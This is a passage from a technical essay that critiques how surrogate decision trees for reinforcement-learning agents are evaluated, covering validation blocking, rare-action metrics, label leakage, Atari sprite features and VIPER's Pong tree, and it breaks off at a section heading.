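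None of this work involved agents or surrogate trees. *Structure in your data can undermine your model validations*, a summary on Ecography's own site, says the simulations had spatial and phylogenetic structure. The closest parallel to an agent's recording is a case study with animal tracking data that used individuals and groups as blocks. But the reason for blocking is the same in both fields, and it seems stronger for an agent that produces a new frame several times a second.

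Blocked scores have weaknesses too. If the agent started right next to the platform in only one episode, holding out that episode removes every example of the situation, and the tree will do worse than one fitted to all the data. With few episodes, the result may also depend heavily on one or two of them. More data would address both problems and is easy to collect here, because the simulator can run more episodes and supply the segmentation, and the network labels every frame. Leave-one-out is most useful when examples are scarce, as they are in many medical studies. Here the number of frames was a choice, and recording another thousand would surely have been less work than fitting 900,000 trees.

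### Rare actions

Blocking doesn't solve the problem of the agent on the straight track, where a tree scores well by always predicting the most common action. Suppose, purely as an example, that one of the agents goes forward in 90 per cent of frames, doesn't turn in 80 per cent and stays on the ground in 95 per cent. Three trees with a single leaf each, which always predict these moves, have a pooled accuracy of

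(0.90 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.883

These trees never predict a turn or a jump, so they describe an agent that could not do the task. Hachaj and Piekarczyk don't report how often their agents chose each move, so we don't know how far above such a baseline the published scores are.

Several standard measures deal with this. The recall of an action is the share of the frames in which the network chose that action for which the tree predicts it too. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, so a rare action counts as much as a common one. A tree that always gives the same answer scores 1/2 when there are two actions and 1/3 when there are three. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if tree and network chose independently, each with its usual frequencies:

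κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = Σ q(a) r(a), summed over the actions

Here p₀ is the observed agreement, q(a) is how often the network chooses action a, and r(a) is how often the tree predicts it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the network jumps in 50 of 1,000 frames. One tree never predicts a jump. Another predicts 50 jumps, 30 of them correctly.

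| Measure | Tree that never jumps | Tree that finds 30 of 50 jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.950 | 0.960 |
| Recall for "jump" | 0 | 0.60 |
| Recall for "stay" | 1 | 0.98 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.58 |

The first tree gives no information about when the agent jumps, while the second captures a good part of the pattern. Yet their accuracies differ by only 0.01, and in a score pooled over three outputs the difference shrinks to 0.003, which is as small as the smallest gain from Grad-CAM on any of the 12 networks.

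The published scores don't rule out that the trees missed every jump. A score of 0.984 means about 48 errors, so if that agent jumped in 48 frames or fewer, the jumping trees could have missed every jump while the other trees made no mistakes. This extreme case probably didn't happen. The printed jumping tree, which belongs to another network, does predict a jump in one of the example frames. Still, the agent jumps to get onto the platform, so a reader would want to know the jumping trees' recall.

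Near-copies affect all of these measures. If each of five jumps lasts ten frames, a recall of 0.60 on the 50 frames could mean that the tree recognised three jumps completely and missed two. Five jumps are very few for judging a rule. It would help to know the recall for jumps from held-out episodes and the number of separate jumps used to calculate it.

### From single outputs to complete actions

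Pooling also counts a prediction as partly correct when the combined action is wrong. If the agent should run and jump but only jumps, it lands back on the ground in front of the platform, yet the pooled score gives the trees two points out of three for that frame.

At a pooled score of 0.97, or 90 errors, the joint agreement (the share of frames on which all three trees are right) is between 91 per cent and 97 per cent. It reaches 97 per cent if the trees always err on the same frames, so that the errors affect only 30 frames. If each tree were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the joint agreement would be 0.97³, or about 91.3 per cent, near the lower end of the range.

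Errors may well coincide in practice, for instance when the agent reaches the platform and changes its running and jumping together, and the joint agreement would then be higher. The pooled score also does not show which output is hardest to predict, because 90 errors could mean three trees at 0.97 each or two perfect trees and one at 0.91. Hachaj and Piekarczyk must have computed the predictions for each output to obtain the pooled score, so they could have reported the separate and joint scores without further experiments.

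### Features that depend on the answer

The heat map may introduce a different kind of error, in which the tree's inputs reveal the action it has to predict. Whether it does depends on which move each map explains, which Hachaj and Piekarczyk do not make clear. In their pseudocode, C stands for the network's classification results for the image, and the loop that computes the heat maps runs over the members of C. This suggests that each map explains the move the network has just chosen. If so, the jumping tree would receive features from the "jump" map when the agent jumped and from the "stay" map when it didn't. The source code published with the article should show which scores the maps explain, and so whether this inference from the pseudocode is correct.

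If this reading is right, the label affects the features directly. In an invented frame, the platform is at the bottom of the view. The "jump" map gives the platform 90 per cent of the weight in the South region, so South_Platform is 0.9. The "stay" map lies entirely on the sky, so no pixel in the South region has any weight and South_Platform is 0. A threshold at 0.5 separates the two maps, and therefore the two moves, even though the picture is the same. The tree would predict the network's choice correctly even if that choice depended on something that none of the tree's features describe.

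This problem is known as label leakage. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call an explanation method class-dependent if its result changes with the class it explains, and they include Grad-CAM. They prove that such a method can leak the true label if the user chooses that label as the class to explain. The features it rates highest may then predict the label better than all the features together, because the method gives low ratings to features that count against the label. Many of the class-dependent methods had this effect on electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries when they were used to explain the true label.

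Explaining the class the model predicts avoids that leak. The prediction is computed from the input alone, so the explanation can't, on average, contain more information about the true label than the input did. This does not rule out the leak for a surrogate tree, because the tree's target is the network's prediction, which also selects the map. The tree also never receives the full image, so the map can add information that the object areas lack.

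A second proof in *Don't be fooled*, closer to the Unity case, shows that an explanation of the predicted class can make that class appear more likely than it is. In the paper's example, a model gives a patient a 52 per cent risk of dying. If software highlights only the notes that support this prediction, a doctor in a hurry will miss those that count against it. But the proofs concern subsets of highly rated features, whereas Hachaj and Piekarczyk use the ratings to weight areas within a region. The theory shows that a leak is possible but gives no estimate of its size in their trees.

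*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example from L2X, a method that trains one model to select the important pixels of an image and a second to classify the image from those pixels alone. With a single pixel per image, L2X classified handwritten digits with 96 per cent accuracy. One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. The first model had already classified the image, and the second could infer the class from the position of the selected pixel.

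L2X trains its two models together, so the training rewards such a code. Nothing trains Grad-CAM to help the decision tree, so any code in its maps would be accidental and probably less reliable. CART could still use it, because the experimenter fits the tree after computing the maps. *Have We Learned to Explain?* makes the same point about a common test in which researchers retrain a model on partly hidden images. If the pattern of hidden pixels encodes the prediction, the retrained model can learn the code.

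The naive trees act as a control because they use no map through which the answer could leak. They score nearly as well as the Grad-CAM trees, so leakage can't explain most of the agreement. It could explain the Grad-CAM trees' small advantage, but that advantage could equally be genuine if the weights emphasize objects that influence the network's output. At high values of α and t, the Grad-CAM trees often do worse than the naive ones. This is weak evidence against a strong leak, because we wouldn't expect them to do worse if their features reliably revealed the answer.

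A better test would compute the map for a fixed action. For the jumping tree, this means using the "jump" map on every frame, even when the agent stays on the ground. Every feature then comes from the same formula, so the choice of map can't reveal the action. If the output has three moves, the tree could be given the features from all three maps. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath consider a fixed class useful for finding what raises or lowers that class's probability. For the Unity agent, the question would be which parts of the picture favour a jump.

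If the score then fell to the naive level, the gain from Grad-CAM would have come from using the network's decision to select the map. If the gain remained, the weighting itself would contribute to it. The features would still reflect the network's internals. For example, the "jump" map may be blank when nothing in the picture favours a jump, and the tree could use that. The tree would still need the network to run, but it would not need the network's decision in order to predict that decision.

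### Choosing α and t

Luck alone can make the best of 24 settings look better than it is, even if each score is unbiased. If all 24 combinations of α and t were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.003 (about nine predictions in 3,000), the best score would be about 0.006 too high on average. In the real experiment, all settings share the same frames and underlying heat maps, so their scores rise and fall together and the bias is probably smaller. But the best setting beats the unmodified heat map by only 0.005 on average, so even a smaller bias could explain much of the gain.

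The published tables allow a partial check. For each of the 12 networks, one can take the setting with the highest average score on the other 11 and look up its score on the remaining one. This always selects α = 1, with t at either 0.1 or 0.2. The average gain over the naive trees then falls from 0.013 to 0.008, which is also the gain for the unmodified map, so a setting chosen on other agents brings no visible benefit. The 0.005 difference may be luck, or different networks may need different settings. This check can't distinguish between the two, and any inflation from near-copies and leakage affects it too.

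Nested validation can answer the question for a single network. It has an outer loop that measures the result and an inner loop that makes the choices:

1. Set one episode aside for testing.
2. Using only the other episodes, compare all settings by holding out each of these episodes in turn.
3. Fit a new tree to all of them with the setting that did best.
4. Test this tree on the episode set aside in step 1.
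5. Repeat with a different test episode until each has been used once, and average the results.

The test episode does not influence the choice of setting, so the average is a fair estimate of how well the whole procedure works, including that choice. If the experimenter also compares different depths or sets of regions, those comparisons belong in step 2.

Nested validation is computationally feasible. With ten episodes, 24 Grad-CAM settings and the naive variant, it needs 6,780 trees for the three outputs of one network, compared with 75,000 for the leave-one-out tests.

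### Which tree the score belongs to

Each published score comes from the trees fitted in the leave-one-out rounds, not from the tree printed in the figure, which was presumably fitted to all 1,000 frames. At least two of the three printed trees also have a depth limit that the scored trees may not have had.

The distinction matters even without a difference in depth. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model fitted to the data at hand from the average error of models the same algorithm would produce from other samples of the same size. Someone who wants to use a particular model needs the first figure, while the second is more useful for comparing algorithms. *Cross-validation* proves that, for linear models fitted by least squares to independent data, cross-validation estimates the second more accurately than the first. If the inputs stay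 fixed and only the outcomes are redrawn, the cross-validation estimate is even statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, so a sample that gives an excellent score is no more likely than others to have produced an accurate model.

This proof doesn't cover decision trees or consecutive frames. Any two of the 1,000 training sets share 998 frames, so most of the trees are probably very similar to the printed one, unless a single frame can change an early split. But since the score can fail to track the fitted model even in the simple case the proof covers, we can't assume that it tracks a printed tree. The scores are better evidence about the method, because they estimate how well trees of this kind tend to match the network on frames like these. The reservations about near-copies still apply.

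The scores also come without a margin of error, and the obvious calculation would give one that is too small. For a score of 0.97 on 3,000 independent predictions, the standard error is about 0.003. Errors on neighbouring frames tend to occur together, however. If they came in runs of ten, the recording would contain about as much information as 300 independent predictions, and the standard error would be about 0.01. Most of the differences between the naive and the Grad-CAM trees are of roughly that size. (A direct comparison on the same frames can be more precise than either score, but its precision also depends on how the errors cluster.)

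Margins of error from cross-validation can be too narrow even when the data are independent. Each example is used for both fitting and testing, so the errors in different rounds are correlated. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals designed to miss the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. They propose a correction called nested cross-validation, which estimates the width of the interval and is unrelated to the procedure for choosing α and t.

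A more direct test of the printed trees would be to leave them unchanged, let the network play 50 new episodes and compare its moves with the trees' predictions on every frame. Because the trees were not built from these episodes, the result would apply to the printed rules themselves. It could include the recall for each move and the share of frames on which all three trees are right. The variation between the 50 episodes would also give a usable margin of error, since it accounts for the similarity between frames within an episode.

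## Atari agents: trees on sprites and on learned object features

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) tested surrogate trees on complete episodes that they had not used to fit the trees. Their agents played games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console that researchers now emulate. The agents' screens contain only colours, so Sieusahai and Guzdial had to recover the objects from the picture, whereas the simulator in the Unity study could report which object it had drawn at each pixel.

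### Turning pixels into sprites

Their algorithm assumes that every sprite (a movable object on the screen) is a connected patch of a single colour. It halves the resolution to 105 by 80 pixels and takes the most common colour as the background. Starting from a pixel outside the background, it collects neighbours of the same colour, then their neighbours of that colour, until the patch is complete. It repeats this until every pixel outside the background belongs to a patch.

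Each patch gets x and y coordinates and a velocity, the change in position since the previous time step. When several sprites look the same, like the aliens in Space Invaders, the algorithm sorts them by position. The tree can then test whether the ball is left of a certain column or the paddle is moving right.

The assumption sometimes fails. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle of the same colour, so the algorithm merges the two into a new sprite whenever they touch. Sieusahai and Guzdial found this sprite in the tree and thought that anyone who knows the game could still read it. Boxing is harder because the boxer's moving hand keeps changing the outline, which creates many different sprites that each occur in few frames.

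Sieusahai and Guzdial prove that the conversion loses nothing, because one can rebuild the frame from its patches. The proof covers only one frame at the reduced resolution. Such agents usually see the last few frames together, and velocities summarise only part of that history. The proof also does not show that a tree can make good use of the information.

### Agreement on 13 games

The agents were Rainbow networks, an improved version of the deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the expected return after taking that action, and chooses the action with the highest value. Sieusahai and Guzdial trained one agent on each of 13 games for a million time steps. They included Boxing and Demon Attack because both violate the assumption about sprites.

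For each game they recorded 25 episodes, in which the agent did nothing for the first 0 to 24 steps to vary the starting positions. They also made recordings with "sticky actions", where the emulator repeats the previous action instead of the agent's chosen one a quarter of the time. For these recordings, the tree received the previous action as an extra feature. The surrogates were scikit-learn decision trees with default settings, which set no depth limit.

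The table gives the percentage of frames on which the surrogate and the agent agreed, first in five-fold cross-validation and then on five new episodes with 25 to 29 idle steps.

| Game | Cross-validated | Cross-validated, sticky | New episodes | New episodes, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 89.5 | 81.6 | 96.2 | 90.0 |
| Gopher | 93.5 | 84.6 | 98.1 | 83.4 |
| Breakout | 92.3 | 85.6 | 98.2 | 96.3 |
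| Star Gunner | 87.5 | 73.9 | 95.0 | 82.4 |
| Pong | 90.3 | 82.4 | 90.0 | 83.6 |
| Qbert | 97.5 | 91.8 | 99.1 | 97.2 |
| Space Invaders | 78.9 | 78.0 | 99.5 | 65.3 |
| Seaquest | 93.2 | 66.2 | 99.0 | 72.6 |
| Ms Pacman | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| Kung Fu Master | 98.7 | 88.1 | 99.9 | 85.5 |
| Asterix | 95.7 | 91.2 | 95.7 | 66.9 |
| Demon Attack | 87.7 | 79.6 | 67.8 | 64.6 |
| Boxing | 74.1 | 77.6 | 58.0 | 76.2 |

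The columns with sticky actions are probably the better guide. Without sticky actions, the emulator adds no randomness, so an episode with 25 idle steps may closely resemble one with 24, and the new episodes may contain near-copies of the old ones. With sticky actions, average agreement is about 82 per cent in both tests, although it falls sharply on new episodes of Asterix and Space Invaders.

The Asterix entry in the third column looks like a copying mistake, because it is identical to the cross-validated one, including the margin of error and the second reported measure. Space Invaders rises from 78.9 to 99.5, a surprising gain on episodes the tree has never seen.

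The second measure, cross-entropy, penalises a model for giving a low probability to the correct action. A fully grown tree normally gives one action a probability of 1 and all others 0, and scikit-learn's usual function gave a loss of about 34.5 for each resulting error. Gopher's cross-validated error rate of 6.49 per cent times 34.5 is 2.24, which matches the published cross-entropy. For the new Pong episodes without sticky actions, the same calculation gives about 3.45, but the published value is 0.33. At least some of that column therefore seems to come from a different model, or from trees with different settings.

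Sieusahai and Guzdial don't report how often each agent chose its most common action, so it is hard to judge how good 82 per cent is. They also did not test the trees by having them play the games.

### Swapping the important sprites

They checked whether the agent and the surrogate respond to the same sprites, using an ensemble of 100 trees as the surrogate instead of a single tree. They ranked the sprites in a frame by their influence on the surrogate's prediction and replaced the feature values of the top 10 per cent with values from other recorded frames. Out of up to 800 such replacements, they chose the one that most reduced the surrogate's support for its original action. They showed the altered frame to the agent only after making this choice.

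In a test on 200 altered frames, the agent changed its action 72 per cent of the time on average across the games, from 40.6 per cent in Asterix to 94.6 per cent in Ms Pacman. Sieusahai and Guzdial take this as a sign of strong alignment between the surrogate and the agent. The evidence would be much stronger with a control that swapped sprites at random, because an agent that reacts to any disturbance would also score highly. Boxing has a rate of 86 per cent even though its agreement is the lowest of all the games in both tests without sticky actions. The test also counts every change of action as a success, even if the new action isn't the one the surrogate predicted.

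### How features limit fidelity

Since no tree can match a network that acts differently on two images with the same feature values, the features set a ceiling on fidelity, which one can calculate. Let P(z) be the share of frames with feature vector z, and P(a | z) the share of those frames in which the network chooses action a. The best possible tree predicts the most common action for every vector, so its fidelity is at most

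F ≤ Σ P(z) · maxₐ P(a | z), summed over the feature vectors z.

Suppose that 10 per cent of frames share one feature vector, and that the network turns left in 70 per cent of these frames and right in 30 per cent. The best leaf predicts "left" and is wrong on 3 per cent of all frames, so the tree's fidelity can't exceed 97 per cent. A deeper tree doesn't help, but if we add a feature that separates the two groups, one extra split can recover all three points.

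A tree may therefore score poorly because it lacks the necessary features, even if the policy is simple. The network in this example might turn right whenever a lamp is red. A tree without a feature for the lamp would fail to reproduce this simple rule, and someone who saw only its score might conclude that the policy was too complicated for a tree. The region features of the Unity agent could cause the same problem, since a platform fills the same share of a region whether it is in the left half or the right half.

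The limit isn't always visible in the recorded frames, because finely graded features give nearly every frame its own vector, and a deep tree can fit them all. The missing information then causes errors on new episodes. If an agent samples its actions at random, there is a limit even with perfect features, because the agent can act differently on two identical images.

Sieusahai and Guzdial suspect that the scores for Boxing were poor in the sprite experiment because the tree lacked features for the position of one object relative to another. Lost objects can't explain the scores, since the features retain the whole frame. Relative positions can be worked out from the objects' coordinates, but a tree that tests one coordinate at a time has trouble doing this.

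Suppose an agent moves left whenever the ball is to the left of the paddle, and all positions are equally likely. A tree can reproduce this policy exactly with one test on the difference between the two x coordinates. If it can only test the coordinates separately, it might divide the paddle's range into eight equal strips and use one threshold for the ball in each. This takes 16 leaves and still gets 1/32 of the positions wrong. The loss is again about three percentage points, but here a larger tree would reduce it.

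An experimenter can investigate why a tree disagrees with the network by fitting a much more flexible model to the same features. If that model agrees with the network far more often on held-out episodes, the tree is failing to use information that the features contain. If it does no better, the features are probably inadequate, although too little data would produce the same result. Sieusahai and Guzdial give no separate figures for their ensemble and single tree, but they mention that the two performed about equally well in both agreement tests. That would suggest that a larger or more sophisticated tree alone would not have helped much.

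### Trees that read every pixel

In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) gave trees all the pixels, so the trees lost none of the image. They used the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. They describe their work as the first to extend this kind of imitation to reinforcement learning, though Craven's elevator tree is about two decades older. Linear model U-trees predict a DQN's Q-values, with one tree per action. Their leaves contain linear formulas instead of constants, so each tree may need fewer leaves.

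The trees split on individual pixels from four consecutive images of 80 by 80 pixels. Liu and colleagues compared the U-tree with CART and with M5, an older algorithm that can also put linear formulas in the leaves. M5 came closest to the network's Q-values, with an average error of 0.016, compared with 0.018 for CART and 0.019 for the U-tree. But when the trees played the game, the U-tree earned the highest average reward of the three, 98, compared with 79 for CART, 78 for M5 and 123 for the network.

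Liu and colleagues attribute this to the data, which came from the network's whole training and included many poor early moves. CART and M5 gave all moves equal weight, whereas the U-tree gave more weight to recent ones. They conclude that a tree can approximate the network's values closely without matching its play, because its errors may fall in the states that matter most.

Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, tested pruning on three control tasks, Cart Pole, Mountain Car and one they call Acrobat, where the agent receives a few physical quantities instead of images. After training, they removed branches if the parent node predicted new data better than the leaves below it. Pruning either improved the match with the Q-values or made no significant difference, but its effect on play was mixed.

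In Cart Pole, the agent has to balance a pole for up to 500 steps. Both networks trained on this task scored 500. Pruning one network's tree cut its median error from 3.30 to 1.20 and roughly halved its number of leaves, but the tree lasted only 19.4 steps before pruning and 17.3 afterwards, compared with 21.4 for random actions. The other network tolerated more noise in its Q-values, and pruning its tree improved play from 53.9 to 62.2 steps. Green and Sheppard suspect that the unsuccessful trees led the agent into states where its policy was unreliable. They recommend trying both the pruned and the unpruned tree on new data.

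### Learning the objects instead

Guiliang Liu and Oliver Schulte, who had both worked on the U-trees, later helped develop Represent And Mimic, a framework meant to replace the pixels with objects that a network discovers by itself (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

Its first part, a network called IMONet, uses an attention network to divide each frame into three masks, which ideally correspond to objects such as the bird, the pillars and the background. An encoder compresses the contents of each mask into 16 numbers, called latent variables, from which a decoder is meant to redraw the object. This reduces each frame from 49,152 numbers to 48.

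The training rewards good reconstructions and also pushes the latent variables towards independence. Ideally the representation is then disentangled, meaning that each variable controls one property, such as an object's height on the screen. Liu and colleagues also want separate training runs to produce the same variables, since otherwise the tree's rules would depend on the run. They therefore give the encoder the action and the reward as additional inputs. With these inputs, variables from separate runs correlated more strongly than they did with an ordinary autoencoder.

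The tree in the second part predicts the advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), rather than which action the agent chooses. Here V(s) is the return the agent expects from state s before committing to an action. An advantage shows how strongly the network prefers an action, which the choice alone does not show. But a small error in the predicted advantages can change which action ranks highest, while a larger error can leave the ranking intact. If the true advantages of "up" and "down" are 0.02 and −0.02, predictions of −0.01 and 0.01 are each off by 0.03 and favour the wrong action. If the true advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, predictions of 0.2 and −0.2 are each off by 0.3 but still favour the right one.

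### A price for every split

Liu and colleagues choose the tree with a minimum-description-length objective, an idea from data compression. Imagine a sender who has to transmit all the advantages to a receiver who already knows the features. The sender can transmit a tree first and then the corrections to its predictions. A larger tree takes longer to send but needs smaller corrections. The method looks for the tree that minimises

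log(average variance within the leaves) + λ · (description length of the tree),

where λ sets the price of size. For all but the smallest trees, the description length is close to one bit per node. A split adds two nodes, so it costs about 2λ. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.05, and if both terms use logarithms to base 2, a split pays for itself when it removes about 7 per cent of the remaining variance.

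The published trees are larger than this formula allows. A tree with 62 leaves would beat a single leaf only if it removed more than 98 per cent of the variance, but the results for Flappy Bird imply that it removed about 83 per cent. The code probably weights the two terms differently from the formula.

Represent And Mimic chooses splits with Monte Carlo tree search. Before choosing each split, it runs 200 trials that extend the tree in different ways and score the results, with more trials for the splits that have done well so far. It can therefore choose a split that is useful only once further splits are added below it, whereas CART would choose each split for its immediate gain. The search needs more computation than CART.

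### Smaller trees, but no test of play

Liu and colleagues recorded 50,000 data points from each of three agents, which played Flappy Bird, Space Invaders and Assault, another Atari shooting game. They set aside 10 per cent of the data for testing. Their main measure is variance reduction, which is how much variation in the advantages the splits account for, so higher is better. The table gives this measure with the number of leaves in brackets. Each CART leaf had to contain at least 10 data points. The table also includes a version of VIPER adapted to predict advantages. VIPER refits a tree several times on states that the tree itself reaches.

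| Input and algorithm | Flappy Bird | Space Invaders | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, CART | 0.085 (1,007) | 0.050 (705) | 0.048 (642) |
| Pixels, VIPER | 0.086 (453) | 0.046 (525) | 0.053 (653) |
| Pixels, M5 with constant leaves | 0.096 (1,144) | 0.045 (1,558) | 0.044 (1,605) |
| Ordinary autoencoder, tree search | 0.078 (61) | 0.048 (85) | 0.066 (85) |
| IMONet, CART | 0.082 (204) | 0.052 (375) | 0.057 (315) |
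| IMONet, tree search | 0.085 (62) | 0.054 (76) | 0.075 (83) |

IMONet's features and the tree search both make the trees smaller. In Flappy Bird, replacing the pixels with IMONet's features reduces CART's tree from 1,007 leaves to 204, and then replacing CART with the tree search reduces it to 62, with almost no change in variance reduction. In the other two games, the fit also improves.

M5 on raw pixels still has the best variance reduction in Flappy Bird, ahead of every tree built on learned features. Liu and colleagues suggest that some latent features can't distinguish states with different action values, the same limit as in the lamp example. A version of M5 with linear formulas in its leaves had an even smaller prediction error, but each of its 612 formulas had a weight for every input. That comes to about 30 million weights, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

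The comparison is less fair because the tree search receives the reward that followed the action, as well as the latent variables and the action, whereas the pixel trees apparently receive only states and actions. In Space Invaders and Assault, whose agents estimate V but not Q, Liu and colleagues compute the advantage as V(s′) + r − V(s), where s′ is the next state and r the reward. The reward is thus both an input and part of the target, which could explain some of the improvement in those two games. The reward is also unavailable when the agent has to act.

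Liu and colleagues do not report how often the trees would choose the same action as the network or how well they would play. Results with the U-trees three years earlier had shown that a tree can fit the values well and still play poorly, so the small trees may play poorly even if they summarize the advantages well.

### Who explains the features?

One rule from the Flappy Bird tree assigns the action "down" an advantage of 0.23 if Z₃,₁ is at least 0.12 and Z₃,₄ is at least 0.71. To understand the rule, a person first has to find out what the two variables mean. Liu and colleagues interpret a variable by moving it from its lowest to its highest value while holding the others fixed. The decoder generates an image at each step, and a person describes what changes. They conclude that Z₃,₁ captures the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar.

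Liu and colleagues tested such descriptions on 12 reinforcement-learning practitioners from four universities. All 12 recognised the meaning of the latent variables in a multiple-choice question, compared with seven for heat maps and four for highlighted pixels. Ten preferred the tree with latent features to the other explanations. These results are encouraging, but they cover one very simple game. Even in that game, the learned objects don't quite match the ones a person would name, since the slides for the participants describe the third "object" as the bird and part of a pillar. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that clear meanings aren't guaranteed in other games.

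Using learned features thus shifts part of the interpretation from the network to the encoder. The tree is readable only if the description of each variable is correct for all frames, including those nobody has looked at. The encoder may also omit something the agent needs. It is trained to reconstruct frames, and leaving out a bullet of a few pixels barely increases the reconstruction error, even though the bullet can end the game.

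*ReShap* (2026) includes surrogate trees for the lunar-landing task LunarLander, which can be read directly as thresholds on position, velocity, angle and leg contact. Its Atari trees instead split on 16 features from a convolutional network, labelled F₁ to F₁₆, so a threshold on F₇ explains little until someone works out what F₇ represents. The paper prints trees of depth three but reports fidelity and return for the full trees. For one type of agent, the tree has a single leaf in both Atari games because the agent always took the same action.

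*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) avoids the problem by using versions of the Atari games that supply the objects directly. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) again shows that agreement and quality of play can differ. Its tree for RoadRunner agreed with the DQN on only 54.7 per cent of decisions but played slightly better.

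### Camera images

Neither approach is easy to apply to real camera images. Photographs rarely contain patches of exactly one colour, and Sieusahai and Guzdial expected their algorithm to need an extension even for video games with richer graphics. A search of arXiv for 2025 and 2026 found no surrogate tree fitted to a trained policy that acts on photographs or robot-camera images. Recent surrogates often use numerical states as input. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the trees take 50 state features as input, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) covers control tasks such as CartPole and Walker2D.

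In the closest case, *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the tree makes the decisions itself. The system uses a robot's camera image to select the next skill, such as opening a microwave. A vision-language model first labels the training images with yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the bread is inside the microwave. A small network learns to estimate these concepts from the image, and a tree with a maximum depth of 7 learns to choose the skill that an expert chose. The tree doesn't explain an already trained policy, so its scores don't measure fidelity.

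The experiment does show how much adding a missing feature can improve a tree. In one task the robot has to heat bread and uses some skills more than once, so it needs to know what it has already done. With only the concepts from the current image, the tree got through 35.7 per cent of an episode on average before its first wrong choice. When Wen and colleagues added the concepts from the previous step, this rose to 84.6 per cent with the same depth limit.

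They also trace one mistake to the concept network. The bread was in the microwave, but the network gave "bread inside microwave" a value of 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree chose to open the door. When they set the value to 1, the tree correctly chose to close it. If the tree were a surrogate for a separate policy, the same error would make it disagree with the policy, even if the policy had recognised the bread and followed exactly the rule in the tree.

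## Pong and the closed-loop test

Sieusahai and Guzdial never had their trees play a game, but Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, they had a tree play Atari Pong, and it won every point. They designed their method, VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction), to produce a policy whose properties software can prove, not to explain the network. This affects what we can conclude about surrogates from their results.

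### The tree that plays Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The network, a DQN, receives images, while the tree receives variables that Bastani and colleagues extracted from the images: the ball's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. They call this a seven-dimensional state, although they list eight variables, none of which describes the opponent's paddle.

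The possible moves are up, down and stay. The return is the player's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. VIPER grew 80 trees one after another and sampled ten episodes for each. The DQN averaged 21.0 over 50 games, and the extracted tree, with 769 nodes, also scored 21.0.

A binary tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests and 385 leaves, so at least one path has nine or more tests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that such trees are explainable only in a limited sense, because a person can look up the rule behind a single decision but can't work through the whole tree in their head. A smaller tree played nearly as well: VIPER needed 127 nodes for a return of 20. It needed 31 nodes for a return of 0, which is an even game. Someone who wants to read the tree might accept a return one point lower to have 64 leaves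 instead of 385.

Bastani and colleagues don't report how often the tree and the DQN chose the same move. We can't infer it from the returns, because two quite different ways of playing can both reach the maximum of 21.

### How errors compound

If a tree agrees with its network on 97 per cent of the frames from the network's own games, and its errors are independent, the chance that it completes 100 steps without a disagreement is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. On average, the first disagreement comes at about step 33. After that, the tree may face situations the network would never have reached, and the 97 per cent figure does not apply to them.

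This calculation shows how soon a tree can leave the recorded states, but not how badly it will then play. Real errors tend to cluster, so more games would pass without any than the calculation suggests. Many disagreements between the tree and the policy are also harmless, as they were for Craven's elevators.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the consequences can be. Let H be the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the tree chooses a different action from the network, averaged over the states the network visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

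J(tree) ≤ J(network) + H²ε.

One can see where the square comes from by asking when the tree first disagrees. Until then it visits the same states as the network, so the chance that the first disagreement happens at step t is at most εₜ, the error rate at that step. In the worst case the tree never recovers and pays the full cost on all H − t + 1 remaining steps, including this one. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

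Σ εₜ (H − t + 1) ≤ H Σ εₜ = H²ε.

This doesn't require the errors to be independent. But ε has to be the true error rate on the network's states, so a score inflated by near-copies of the test frames can't be used in its place.

The guarantee is very weak at the levels of agreement that surrogate trees reach. With H = 100 steps and ε = 0.03, the bound on the extra cost is 300, although the total cost can't exceed 100. The tree would have to agree with the network 99.99 per cent of the time to guarantee an extra cost of at most 1.

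Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the lost reward does grow with the square of the horizon, so the bound can't be tightened in general. In many tasks, though, mistakes do less damage. If the network could take over after any single wrong action and limit the lost reward to u, the total loss is at most uHε, where ε is now measured on the states that the tree itself visits. In Pong, a wrong move usually loses at most one rally before a new serve. Bastani and colleagues point out that in cart-pole one mistake can forfeit all later reward, so u can be as large as the horizon.

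### Training on the tree's own states

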